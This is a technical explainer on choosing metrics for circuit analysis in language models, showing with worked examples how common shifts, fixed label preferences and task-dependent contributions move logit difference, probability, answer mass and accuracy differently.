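# Choosing between logit difference, probability and accuracy when a model component favours certain answers

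## What circuit analysis measures, and what output-side bias is

Circuit analysis identifies which parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. An analyst chooses a narrow task, alters one part of the model at a time and measures how much the output changes. The parts that matter for the task, with the connections between them, make up a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" to mean a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They add that the circuit an analyst finds depends on the method, including the measure of performance.

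The choice of measure matters a great deal when a component makes certain answers more likely whatever the question. Suppose that one part of a model raises the score of every personal name by the same amount. Removing it lowers the probability of both the right name and the wrong one but leaves the gap between their scores unchanged, so a metric based on probability shows a large effect and one based on the gap shows none. Output-side bias is the general name for such effects. Defining it properly requires a short account of how a model arrives at an answer.

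### From components to probabilities

The language models discussed here are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. A component is any part of the model whose output an analyst can change separately. It can be an attention head, which brings in information from other positions; an MLP layer, which transforms the information at a single position; or one neuron in an MLP layer. Each head and MLP layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them, so each vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of the early work, has 144 attention heads in 12 layers contributing to the sum, and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 5,120 in 80.

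At the last position the finished sum meets the unembedding matrix, which holds one column of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the sum by a token's column gives that token's logit, its raw score. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the fact that multiplication distributes over addition to split each logit into separate contributions:

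logit(t) = (input embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) · u(t)

Here u(t) is the column for token t. A normalisation step rescales the stream just before this multiplication, so the split is exact only if the scale stays fixed. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that patching any one component of Chinchilla changed the scale little, but they warned that removing components in the last few layers might change it more.

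The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / sum over every token v of exp(logit(v))

Adding the same number to every logit in the vocabulary changes no probability, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Adding a positive number to the logits of only some tokens, such as all names, raises the probabilities of those tokens and lowers the probabilities of all others.

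### Changing one component

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper traced this ability to 26 attention heads, which between them pick out the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

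Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, takes three runs of the model. In the clean run the model reads the sentence above while the analyst stores the components' outputs. In the corrupted run it reads a near copy with a different right answer: if the second half becomes "Mary gave a drink to", the right continuation is "John". For the patched run the analyst feeds in the corrupted sentence again, but overwrites one component's output with its value from the clean run. If the output moves back towards "Mary", the component carried information about which name to give. (Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one.)

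To put a number on this, the analyst can score every run by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A working circuit gives a positive score on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts it. Normalised recovery sets the effect of the patch against the distance between the two:

normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

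If the clean run scores +3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run +1.5, the recovery is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, where 1 means full restoration. Zhang and Nanda measured a recovery of 1.04 in GPT-2 small when they restored the heads that turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of", which locates the parts of the model that handle the person but not the parts that make the answer a country. Similarly, "John" and "Mary" are both names, so a head that promotes names in general may well give the same output in both runs. If so, patching it changes nothing and it doesn't show up on any metric, as Zhang and Nanda remark. The choice of metric matters only when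 the intervention changes such a head's output.

Ablation is more likely to do so. It removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt, and these choices remove different things. Direct logit attribution needs no second run. The analyst multiplies a component's output by u(t) to get what it adds to each logit. This measures only the component's direct effect on the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that the result can mislead when later components erase what an earlier one wrote.

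### The output metrics

An intervention changes tens of thousands of logits, and a metric reduces them to one number. In the table, r is the correct answer and w is a wrong one. The candidate answers are the tokens that count as possible answers to the task, such as the two names or the letters A to D.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit(r) − logit(w), or logit(r) minus the average logit of the wrong candidates |
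| Log probability | log P(r) |
| Probability | P(r) |
| Probability gap | P(r) − P(w) |
| Restricted accuracy | share of prompts on which r has the highest logit among the candidates |
| Full-vocabulary accuracy | share of prompts on which r has the highest logit of all tokens |
| Answer mass | sum of P(k) over all candidates k |
| Restricted probability | P(r) / answer mass |

The logit difference is also the difference between two log probabilities. Each log probability equals the token's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for both tokens and so cancels. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the logit difference geometrically, as the residual stream's projection onto one direction, u(r) − u(w). An analyst can therefore split it among components. The logit difference remains common, and the toolkit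 *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses it by default for circuit discovery. Researchers also use the probability gap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes both metrics for subject-verb agreement, where they compare singular verbs with plural verbs.

Restricted accuracy exists because models put probability on tokens outside the list. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give the case of a model that splits its probability between "whirlpool bath", which is on the list, and "bathtub", which is not. Picking the most probable candidate guarantees an admissible answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits on the same principle and also records the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival. The answer mass is the quantity that this procedure sets aside.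 From the definitions in the table,

P(r) = answer mass × restricted probability

so a component can raise the probability of the right answer by making the model choose better among the candidates, or merely by making it more likely to name any candidate.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task over 100,000 prompts and measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. The model ranked the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calculates that a logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of roughly 33 to 1 between the two names. Most of the remaining probability therefore probably went to tokens that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the model. This lower figure would make sense if the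 right name had to outrank every other token in the vocabulary, although different prompts could explain part of the gap.

### Bias towards answers, and work on the question

Output-side bias is an effect on the answer logits that does not depend on which answer is correct. Its two forms are a common shift, which raises or lowers the logits of all candidate answers by the same amount, and a fixed preference, which favours one candidate over the others. A task-dependent contribution instead moves with the correct answer when the question changes. The numbers below are invented examples of what each head adds to the logits.

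| Head | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all names (common shift) | "Mary" is right: Mary +2, John +2 | "John" is right: Mary +2, John +2 |
| Always raises "A" (fixed preference) | "A" is right: A +2, the rest 0 | "C" is right: A +2, the rest 0 |
| Raises the correct letter (task-dependent) | "A" is right: A +2, the rest 0 | "C" is right: C +2, the rest 0 |

On a question whose answer is "A", the second and third heads do exactly the same thing, so no metric can distinguish them on that prompt.

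Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, documented a fixed preference for "A" in the GPT-2 family. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on which "A" was never correct. In each of five datasets, GPT-2 Large answered "A" on at least 97.6% of the questions, and GPT-2 Small did so on between 32% and 63%. Individual MLP neurons caused part of this preference. One neuron in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large writes a vector that, when projected onto the vocabulary, favours "A" and tokens that begin with it. The neuron's weights fix the vector's direction, so only its strength varies between prompts. These models are small and old, so the figures don't show how strong the preference is in current ones. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, treats such label bias as one of several reasons why a model may fail to match answers to letters.

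The third head in the table resembles the "correct letter" heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla. These heads attend to the letter in front of the right answer and copy it to the output. This explanation held up well for the labels A to D but only partly when random letters replaced them, so even a task-dependent contribution can depend on familiar answer tokens.

Zhang and Nanda's head that raises the logits of all names is hypothetical, but similar heads exist. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied models such as Llama 3 on classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt. They looked for heads whose output lies mostly in the directions of the label tokens, and separately for heads that widen the gap between the correct label and the others. When they ablated the top 3% of the first group, the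 share of outputs that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of the second group lowered accuracy by about 30% and the share of valid labels by only about 10%. The first group is not a pure case of a shift common to all labels, because its score measures how strongly a head writes in the label directions, and a head that favours a single label could also score highly.

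Real components can mix all three effects. What a component adds to a candidate's logit can be treated as the sum of three parts: one that all candidates share, one that this candidate always gets, and one that depends on which answer is correct. The last part may be small, and it may even count against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the name they attend to, usually the correct one, and these negative effects are as task-dependent as the positive ones. A component that follows a fixed rule can also favour different answers on different prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. The name it lowers changes with the prompt, and on every prompt of the indirect-object task it helps the correct answer.

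### What counts as a contribution

A component contributes to the real computation if it helps determine which answer the model gives as the question changes. A head that always raises "A" does not contribute in this sense, even on questions where "A" is right and the head improves the model's score.

The head that raises all names is a harder case. Zhang and Nanda call it important but would leave it out of the indirect-object circuit. Yet producing a name at all is arguably part of the task, since a model that continues the sentence with "the" has failed it. The experiment by Yang and colleagues lends this view some support. Accuracy can never exceed the share of outputs that are valid labels, and in their experiment it dropped drastically when that share collapsed.

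Lieberum and colleagues faced the same choice when deciding what to compare the correct letter's logit with. Subtracting the average logit over A, B, C and D hides any component that singles out those four letters from the rest of the vocabulary. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary shows these components, but also includes components that only push down unrelated tokens. They chose the four-letter average because they wanted to know how the model finds the correct option rather than how it recognises a multiple-choice question. They said that a full investigation would need both.

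The two questions are worth keeping apart because a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues found in 2023 that listing the answer choices in the prompt greatly increased the answer mass, but accuracy fell substantially for some models, including OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. Whether a metric overstates or understates a component's role therefore depends on the question being asked. The name-raising head's logit difference of zero is correct if the question is why the model says "Mary" and not "John", and a large change in probability would overstate what the head does. But if the question is why the model says "Mary" and not "the", the zero misses the head's large contribution.

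## How a shift in the answer logits moves each metric

A head that raises the logit of every name by the same amount doesn't change the logit difference, but it can change the probability of "Mary" a lot. Both effects follow from the softmax function alone. An analyst who knows how much an intervention changes each logit can therefore work out how every metric will change, and can often infer the kind of logit change from the metrics.

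Let d(t) be the change an intervention makes to the logit of token t. For a patch or an ablation, d(t) is the token's final logit in the altered run minus its final logit in the unaltered run, so it includes the effects of later components responding to the intervention. The formulas below are exact under this definition. If d(t) comes from direct logit attribution instead, the formulas describe only the component's direct effect, with the scale of the residual stream held fixed.

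### The two change formulas

As before, r is the correct answer and w a wrong one. The logit difference changes by

change in logit difference = d(r) − d(w)

This formula depends only on the shifts in the two answer logits, so other tokens and the model's starting point don't affect it. A component that widens the gap by 2 scores 2 whether the two answers were equally likely beforehand or one was almost certain. If the metric compares r with the average of several wrong candidates, d(w) becomes the average of their shifts.

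The log probability takes one more step. The new value is logit(r) + d(r) minus the logarithm of the new softmax denominator. Each term of that denominator is the old term, exp(logit(t)), multiplied by exp(d(t)). Dividing by the old denominator turns the old terms into probabilities, which gives

change in log P(r) = d(r) − log( sum over every token t of P(t) · exp(d(t)) )

where P(t) is the probability of token t before the intervention. The subtracted term is a kind of average of all the shifts, in which likely tokens count most. The correct answer becomes more probable only if its own logit rises by more than this average.

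Because the average depends on P(t), the same component can have very different scores on different prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) relate logit difference and log probability to the training loss, which is −log P of the right token. A logit difference is the difference between two such losses, one for each candidate answer. The log probability of the correct answer tracks the training loss itself, so it also reflects any improvement that has nothing to do with the wrong candidate.

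### Answer mass and restricted probability

Taking logarithms turns the product of answer mass and restricted probability into a sum:

log P(r) = log(answer mass) + log(restricted probability)

A common shift changes the answer mass but not the ratios between the candidates' probabilities. If a component adds c to every candidate's logit and nothing to other tokens' logits, it multiplies each candidate's softmax weight by e^c. It therefore also multiplies the odds of the answer mass (the mass divided by the remaining probability) by e^c.

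With two candidates, the restricted probability depends only on the logit difference:

restricted probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit difference))

With two candidates, a logit difference of 1 means a restricted probability of 0.731, and a difference of 3 means 0.953, regardless of the other tokens' logits. The logit difference and the answer mass together therefore determine the probabilities of both candidates. With more candidates, the analyst needs the correct answer's logit difference from each wrong one, because different sets of differences can have the same average.

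The two terms can carry very different information. The software library lm-polygraph, which estimates a model's confidence in its own answers, shows the model one of its answers, asks whether it is true or false, and by default uses log P("True") as the confidence score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this score on three Qwen3 models in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. The models were about to write something else, such as an answer letter, so the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the exam benchmark MMLU. Averaged over the three models, the default score separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on MMLU, and worse than chance on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The restricted probability of "True", calculated at the same position, did much better, scoring 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.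 The default score and the logarithm of the restricted probability differ by exactly the log answer mass, so variation in the answer mass must have obscured the information in the model's preference between "True" and "False".

Restricted probabilities are not always informative, however. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On one item, Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question instead, and the five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Raising that to one half would have required adding about 26 to each of their logits, which would have left their restricted probabilities unchanged.

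The researchers began the model's reply for it with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised the median answer mass above one half. It also improved the forecasts based on restricted probabilities, from 0.493 to 0.615 on the same scale, averaged over the three Qwen3 models. A common shift in the answer logits could not have improved those forecasts, so the added words must also have changed the relative probabilities the models gave to different numbers.

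### Four shifts of the same size

This example uses invented numbers. A task has two candidate answers, A and B. On every prompt, the correct answer starts with a logit of 2 and the wrong answer with a logit of 1. All other tokens together have a softmax weight of e³, or about 20.1, and the most likely of them has a logit of 2.5. The candidates' weights are e² (7.4) and e¹ (2.7), so the denominator is 30.2 and P(correct) is 7.4 / 30.2 = 0.245. The model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, but its most likely token is neither A nor B. The data are counterbalanced, with A correct on half of the prompts and B on the other half.

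Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, of both candidates only (a common shift), of A on every prompt (a fixed preference), or of whichever answer is correct (a task-dependent contribution). The table gives averages over all prompts. In the fixed-preference column, the brackets give the values where A is correct and where B is correct, in that order.

| Metric | Before | Every token +2 | Both candidates +2 | A always +2 | Correct answer +2 |
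|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (3, −1) | 3 |
| P(correct) | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.576 | 0.430 (0.705, 0.155) | 0.705 |
| Log P(correct) | −1.41 | −1.41 | −0.55 | −1.11 (−0.35, −1.86) | −0.35 |
| Probability gap | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.364 | 0.202 (0.670, −0.267) | 0.670 |
| Answer mass | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.788 | 0.659 (0.741, 0.578) | 0.741 |
| Restricted probability | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.611 (0.953, 0.269) | 0.953 |
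| Restricted accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (1, 0) | 1 |
| Full-vocabulary accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (1, 0) | 1 |

The change formula reproduces these values. For the common shift, the sum is 0.335 · e² + 0.665 = 3.14, whose logarithm is 1.14. Log P(correct) therefore rises by 2 − 1.14 = 0.86, from −1.41 to −0.55.

Raising every token's logit by 2 changes nothing in the table, but it raises the correct answer's raw logit from 2 to 4, and some analysts use that logit as a metric. Heimersheim and Nanda call this somewhat unprincipled, because logits have no fixed zero point, and suggest shifting the logits so that their mean over the vocabulary is zero. This removes a shift of the whole vocabulary but leaves a common shift of the two answers almost unchanged, because two tokens barely affect an average over tens of thousands.

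The common shift more than doubles P(correct) and raises full-vocabulary accuracy from 0 to 1, but leaves the logit difference, the restricted probability and the restricted accuracy unchanged. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels the shift, but the probability gap still rises from 0.155 to 0.364 because the shift multiplies both probabilities, and so their difference, by the same factor. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the logit difference for tasks where the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and the probability gap for its other tasks. A component that raises all candidates alike can therefore get credit on the probability-gap tasks but not on the logit-difference tasks.

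A common shift can also make a restricted score safer to rely on without changing it. Some of the probability outside the list may belong to other wordings of a candidate. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that this cannot change the model's choice if the outside probability is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. In the example, the outside probability is 0.665 and the gap is 0.155, so the choice is not secure. After the common shift, the outside probability is 0.212 and the gap is 0.364, so the choice is secure.

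The fixed preference adds 2 to the logit difference wherever A is correct and subtracts 2 wherever B is correct, so the mean does not change. (This also holds for more candidates if the metric subtracts the average logit of all the wrong ones. With four, a preference of 2 adds 2 on a quarter of the prompts and subtracts 2/3 on the rest.) Mean P(correct), however, rises from 0.245 to 0.430. Restricted accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5 because the component makes the model worse at choosing between A and B, but full-vocabulary accuracy rises from 0 to 0.5 because the model becomes much more likely to name one of them.

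The task-dependent shift improves every metric except restricted accuracy, which was already perfect. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, provides a check on the arithmetic: raising one token's logit, with all others fixed, raises the logarithm of that token's odds (its log-odds) by the same amount. Here the odds of the correct answer go from 0.324 to 2.394, a factor of e², so its log-odds do rise by 2. However, a common shift that raises both candidates' logits by 2 also raises the correct answer's log-odds, by 1.43.

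### Working back from the metrics to the shift

Ranking these components by P(correct) puts the task-dependent one first, with a gain of 0.461, but the common shift produces 72% as large a gain and the fixed preference 40%. Only the task-dependent component changes the mean logit difference. The other three look identical on that metric, even though one of them does nothing and another halves the restricted accuracy.

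Taken together, the metrics do separate them:

- If the answer mass changes and the logit difference stays the same on every prompt, the component produces a common shift.
- If the logit difference rises on prompts with one correct answer and falls on prompts with the other, the component has a fixed preference.
- If the logit difference rises whichever answer is correct, the contribution is task-dependent.
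- If no probability changes at all, the component either moved the whole vocabulary together or had no effect on the output.

The analyst can see the fixed preference only by splitting the logit difference by correct answer. The preference's average effect on the logit difference is zero only on counterbalanced data, where each answer is correct equally often.

A rise in answer mass does not by itself show that a component is merely biased towards the candidates. The task-dependent shift, which raises the correct answer's logit by 2, also raises the mass from 0.335 to 0.741, which accounts for 0.79 of the 1.06 gain in log P(correct). This happens because the shift is equivalent to raising both candidates' logits by 1, then raising the correct one by another 1 and lowering the wrong one by 1. Only the second step depends on which answer is correct. By itself it would bring P(correct) to 0.488,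 and the common step supplies the rest of the rise to 0.705. Real components will usually mix both kinds of shift, so it is safer to report how much of each a component produces than to assign it to a single class.

None of these metrics can separate certain descriptions of a component. Lowering every logit except those of the two candidates by 2 gives the same probabilities as raising both candidates' logits by 2, because the results differ only by a constant across the vocabulary. We therefore can't determine from the output whether a head "promotes names" or "suppresses everything else"; that depends on how the head works inside. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem with log probability, which can rise either because the correct answer's logit went up or because a strong competitor's went down. Looking at the individual logits helps distinguish these two cases. *Answer, Assemble,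 Ace* gives a further reason to use logits: they can reveal components that push particular answers down, whereas after softmax a demoted answer and an average one may both have a probability near zero. The paper also uses probabilities, because normalisation separates changes specific to the answer tokens from trends across the whole vocabulary.

KL divergence, which measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another, is less useful for this purpose. In the notation used here, the divergence of the shifted distribution from the original is

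KL = log( sum of P(t) · exp(d(t)) ) − sum of P(t) · d(t)

The KL divergence is 0.47 for the common shift, 0.36 for the fixed preference and 0.45 for the task-dependent shift. A circuit search based on KL divergence would therefore treat a component that raises both candidates as about equal to one that picks the right answer. That may suit an analyst who wants to reproduce the model's full output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also reports a practical problem in the small model Pythia-160M, where rounding turned some probabilities into exact zeros and made the divergence infinite.

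Letter counting gives a real example of something close to a fixed preference. Datta and colleagues asked models how often a letter occurs in a word, using data balanced over the answers 1, 2 and 3. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" in the vast majority of cases, and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. The paper describes the late components as suppressing the correct answer, and measures this by the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one, on prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, a component that always favours "1" will also appear to suppress the correct answer, just as the preference for A lowers P(correct) to 0.155 wherever B is correct. The same component would help on prompts where "1" is correct. The measurement therefore doesn't distinguish suppression from a fixed preference. Patching offers some separate evidence of suppression,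 since restoring one head in the final layer made the result worse, and restoring a head with the same output on every prompt would have had no effect.

### Does raw probability ignore a common shift?

In a June 2026 appendix on metrics, Bayat Makou and colleagues write that a component which boosts the correct and incorrect tokens equally "will show no change in raw probability". They say this is why the raw probability or logit of the correct answer can miss negative components, citing Zhang and Nanda, and Heimersheim and Nanda.

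The worked example contradicts the statement, since an equal boost of 2 takes P(correct) from 0.245 to 0.576. For a common shift of c and an answer mass of M before the intervention, the change formula reduces to

new P(r) / old P(r) = e^c / (1 − M + M · e^c)

If M is 1, the ratio is 1 and the statement is true. If M is close to 0, the ratio is close to e^c, so a shift of 2 raises the probability more than sevenfold. The next table, again with invented numbers, keeps the logit difference at 1 and varies only the answer mass.

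| Answer mass before | P(correct) before | P(correct) after both candidates rise by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.051 |
| 0.335 | 0.245 | 0.576 |
| 0.90 | 0.658 | 0.720 |
| 0.99 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

The statement is therefore a good approximation only when the candidates already have nearly all the probability. An upward common shift multiplies P(correct) by at most 1/M, so when M is 0.99, P(correct) can rise by only about 1%.

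Ablation requires a stricter condition: raw probability is insensitive to a common shift only if the candidates hold nearly all the probability both before and after the intervention. High mass beforehand is not enough, because ablation can remove the boost that kept it high. If the mass is 0.99 and an ablation lowers both candidates' logits by 6, the mass drops to 0.197 and P(correct) falls from 0.724 to 0.144. Yang and colleagues observed such a collapse when they ablated label-writing heads.

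The two cited papers support the opposite view. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it controls for a head that boosts all names, and they warn that probability, or the logit of the correct name alone, may not. Heimersheim and Nanda call probability and log probability unspecific for the same reason. Probability can miss negative components, but Zhang and Nanda give a different reason for this. The correct answer's probability may already be so low in the corrupted run that it can barely fall further.

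The statement seems to be a slip, because the appendix goes on to recommend the logit difference on the grounds that it controls for components that promote both tokens. That would be no advantage over raw probability if raw probability ignored them too. The statement is exactly true of the restricted probability, so it may refer to a softmax over only the two answers. It is not true of the raw logit, which rises by the full amount of the shift. Heimersheim and Nanda are inconsistent about the raw logit. Their summary table lists it as a measure of "John" against "Mary" that is independent of the probability of a name, but they warn in the text that it can pick up components that contribute to many logits. The warning is correct for a head that raises all names.

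The slip does not affect the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues report, because their search removed connections according to KL divergence. However, a search of this kind can keep connections that only raise the logits of all the candidate answers together.

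## Choosing which answers to compare

A logit difference cancels whatever a component adds equally to both logits, so the choice of answers to compare determines which components the metric can't detect. On a multiple-choice question, for example, an analyst can compare the correct letter's logit with that of one wrong letter, the average over all the letters, or the average over the whole vocabulary, and each comparison can identify different components as important.

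The answers also have to be tokens the model would produce. Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts to Chinchilla with "Answer: (" so that a bare letter would come next. Otherwise the model tended to split its probability among several almost identical tokens for the same letter.

### Four letters or the whole vocabulary

Lieberum and colleagues used questions from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did well. They applied direct logit attribution to each component and averaged the results over 128 randomly chosen prompts. A simple identity connects the two reference points they considered, the average over A to D and the average over the whole vocabulary:

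effect relative to the vocabulary = effect relative to the four letters + (average over the four letters − average over the vocabulary)

The term in brackets measures how much the component promotes the four letters as a group. The vocabulary comparison includes this term, but the four-letter comparison does not. Lieberum and colleagues, who chose the four-letter comparison, acknowledge finding several components that help identify the possible answers regardless of which is correct, and leaving them out of their analysis.

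The term in brackets also grows when a component only lowers the logits of other tokens. Lowering those logits raises the probability of the correct answer, so the paper's statement that such a component reduces this probability must be a slip.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the result of each comparison for the correct letter. In each cell, the first number applies when A is correct, the second applies when B, C or D is correct, and the number in brackets is the average over counterbalanced data. The four letters are too few to noticeably affect the average over the vocabulary.

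| What the component does | Relative to the four letters | Relative to the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to all four letters | 0, 0 (0) | +2, +2 (+2) |
| Always adds 2 to A | +1.5, −0.5 (0) | +2, 0 (+0.5) |
| Adds 2 to A, but only when A is correct | +1.5, 0 (+0.375) | +2, 0 (+0.5) |
| Adds 2 to the correct letter | +1.5, +1.5 (+1.5) | +2, +2 (+2) |

When the correct letter is compared with the whole vocabulary, a component that raises all four letters looks exactly like one that finds the correct letter. A component with a fixed preference for A also looks like one that recognises when A is correct, even after the analyst splits the results by correct letter. Comparing the four letters with each other distinguishes all four components, if the analyst checks the split results as well as the average.

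The four-letter comparison can still miss whatever makes a model answer with a letter at all. Lieberum and colleagues gave Chinchilla and its 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter relatives an artificial test, in which the model only had to say which of four options matched a given token. The two smaller models had an average loss of log 4, or about 1.39, the same as a uniform guess among four answers. They predicted a letter from A to D, but could not tell which one was correct. A four-letter comparison would find few components in these models that consistently help the correct letter, although something in them must be producing the letters.

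### The components that favour the correct letter in Chinchilla

In Chinchilla, 45 of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. That sum excludes components with a consistently negative effect, so the 80% is not a share of the net effect. It also concerns only the choice among the four answer letters.

The researchers then patched all 45 components together, using their outputs from a prompt with a different correct answer, and recovered most of the model's loss and accuracy. (The effects of patching them one at a time matched their direct effects only loosely.) But both prompts were multiple-choice questions with the same four letters, so components that promote the letters in general probably behaved much the same in both runs. The test therefore can't show whether the 45 components would be enough to make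 the model answer with a letter at all.

To see how the 32 heads worked, Lieberum and colleagues looked at where each one attended from the last position, weighting the attention by the size of the information it carried. They sorted the heads into four groups, without sharp boundaries:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option. The head with the largest direct effect belongs to this group.
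- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label.
- Amplification heads come late in the model and attend to the last few tokens. The researchers suspect that they strengthen information that is already there.

It is puzzling that uniform and single letter heads made the list, since adding the same amount to every letter, or always favouring one letter, averages zero on the four-letter comparison when each letter is correct equally often. The 128 prompts were a random sample, so they may have been somewhat imbalanced, but the effect would be small. If A were correct on 30% of the prompts, a head that always added 2 to A's logit would score only 0.1 on average. It seems more likely that the outputs of these heads vary somewhat with the correct answer, in ways that their average attention doesn't reveal.

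Lieberum and colleagues note that most single letter heads can't solve the task alone, because a label usually carries no information about which option is right. The label D is an exception because it comes after the other three options, so the model could already have ruled them out. Several single letter heads might still solve the task together.

Most of the 13 MLP layers contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, but did little or made the result worse for the other letters. This pattern was clearest when the correct letter was measured against the other letters, as the invented example would suggest, because a preference for A then lowers the score whenever A is wrong. An average over all prompts would hide the pattern. Treating a whole MLP layer as one component may hide more, since different neurons within it could favour different letters.

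### Raising every letter and choosing between them

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* looked for the same division in smaller open models, mainly Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. The researchers gave the model HellaSwag questions, which ask for the most plausible continuation of a text, with three solved examples in each prompt. For questions the model answered correctly, they multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding matrix. They defined the logit difference as the logit of the predicted letter minus the highest logit among the other letters.

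At layer 29, the attention output and the MLP output both greatly increased the letters' logits. The MLP output raised all four, but its logit difference was close to zero. The logit difference came from the attention outputs at layers 26, 27 and 29, even though an attention layer in this model has half as many parameters as an MLP layer. The researchers attribute this to attention's ability to fetch information from the options' positions, which an MLP layer can't do.

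The layer-29 MLP would thus have almost no measured effect on the logit difference. Its measured effect on the probability of the correct letter could be large, unless the letters already held nearly all the probability. But a near-zero average effect on the logit difference doesn't prove that the MLP treats all letters alike. Averaging over questions with different correct letters could largely cancel out preferences like those in Chinchilla's MLP layers.

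Layer 31 instead raised the logits of all tokens, which had no effect on probability and wouldn't affect a logit difference either. Someone who plotted only the raw logits of the four letters would see a large final increase and might conclude that the layer promotes the answers.

This is one reason the study reports probabilities as well as logits. Probabilities also show how the answer tokens compare with the rest of the vocabulary, which determines what the model writes if it always picks the most likely token. They allow comparisons between models whose logits differ in scale, too. Logits show what each component adds directly to the sum.

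Adding solved examples to the prompt increased the logits of all the answer letters in layers 29 to 31. It also raised the predicted letter so far above other tokens that it received nearly all the probability. Accuracy was similar with and without the examples, but the researchers scored it among the four letters only, so it could not reflect the extra probability on the answer letters.

The division of labour was much less clear among individual heads. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any answer letter. The heads with a high summed contribution to the letters were mostly the same ones that made a large difference between them. Some heads also had roles specific to certain letters. Results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B were similar.

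This counts against separating heads that promote the answer format from heads that select the answer. However, the overlap is partly arithmetic. A head that adds 2 to the correct letter's logit and nothing to the others has a sum of 2 and a difference of 2, so a large sum isn't evidence that a head affects all the letters equally. Discarding every head with a large sum as bias would remove most of the heads that select the answer.

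### One wrong answer, the strongest, or the average

With two candidates, there is only one wrong answer to subtract. In patching, the natural wrong answer to use is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. A prompt corrupted with random noise has no definite answer, so in that case Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the corresponding prompt with replaced words.

With four candidate answers, different choices of which to compare can give different results. In this invented example, A is correct, and an analyst ablates components X and Y one at a time.

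| | Before | Without X | Without Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B, C, D | 4, 3, 1, −1 | 4, 5, 0, −2 | 4, 3, 1, −7 |
| A minus B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A minus C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A minus the strongest wrong answer | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A minus the average wrong answer | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Restricted probability of A | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

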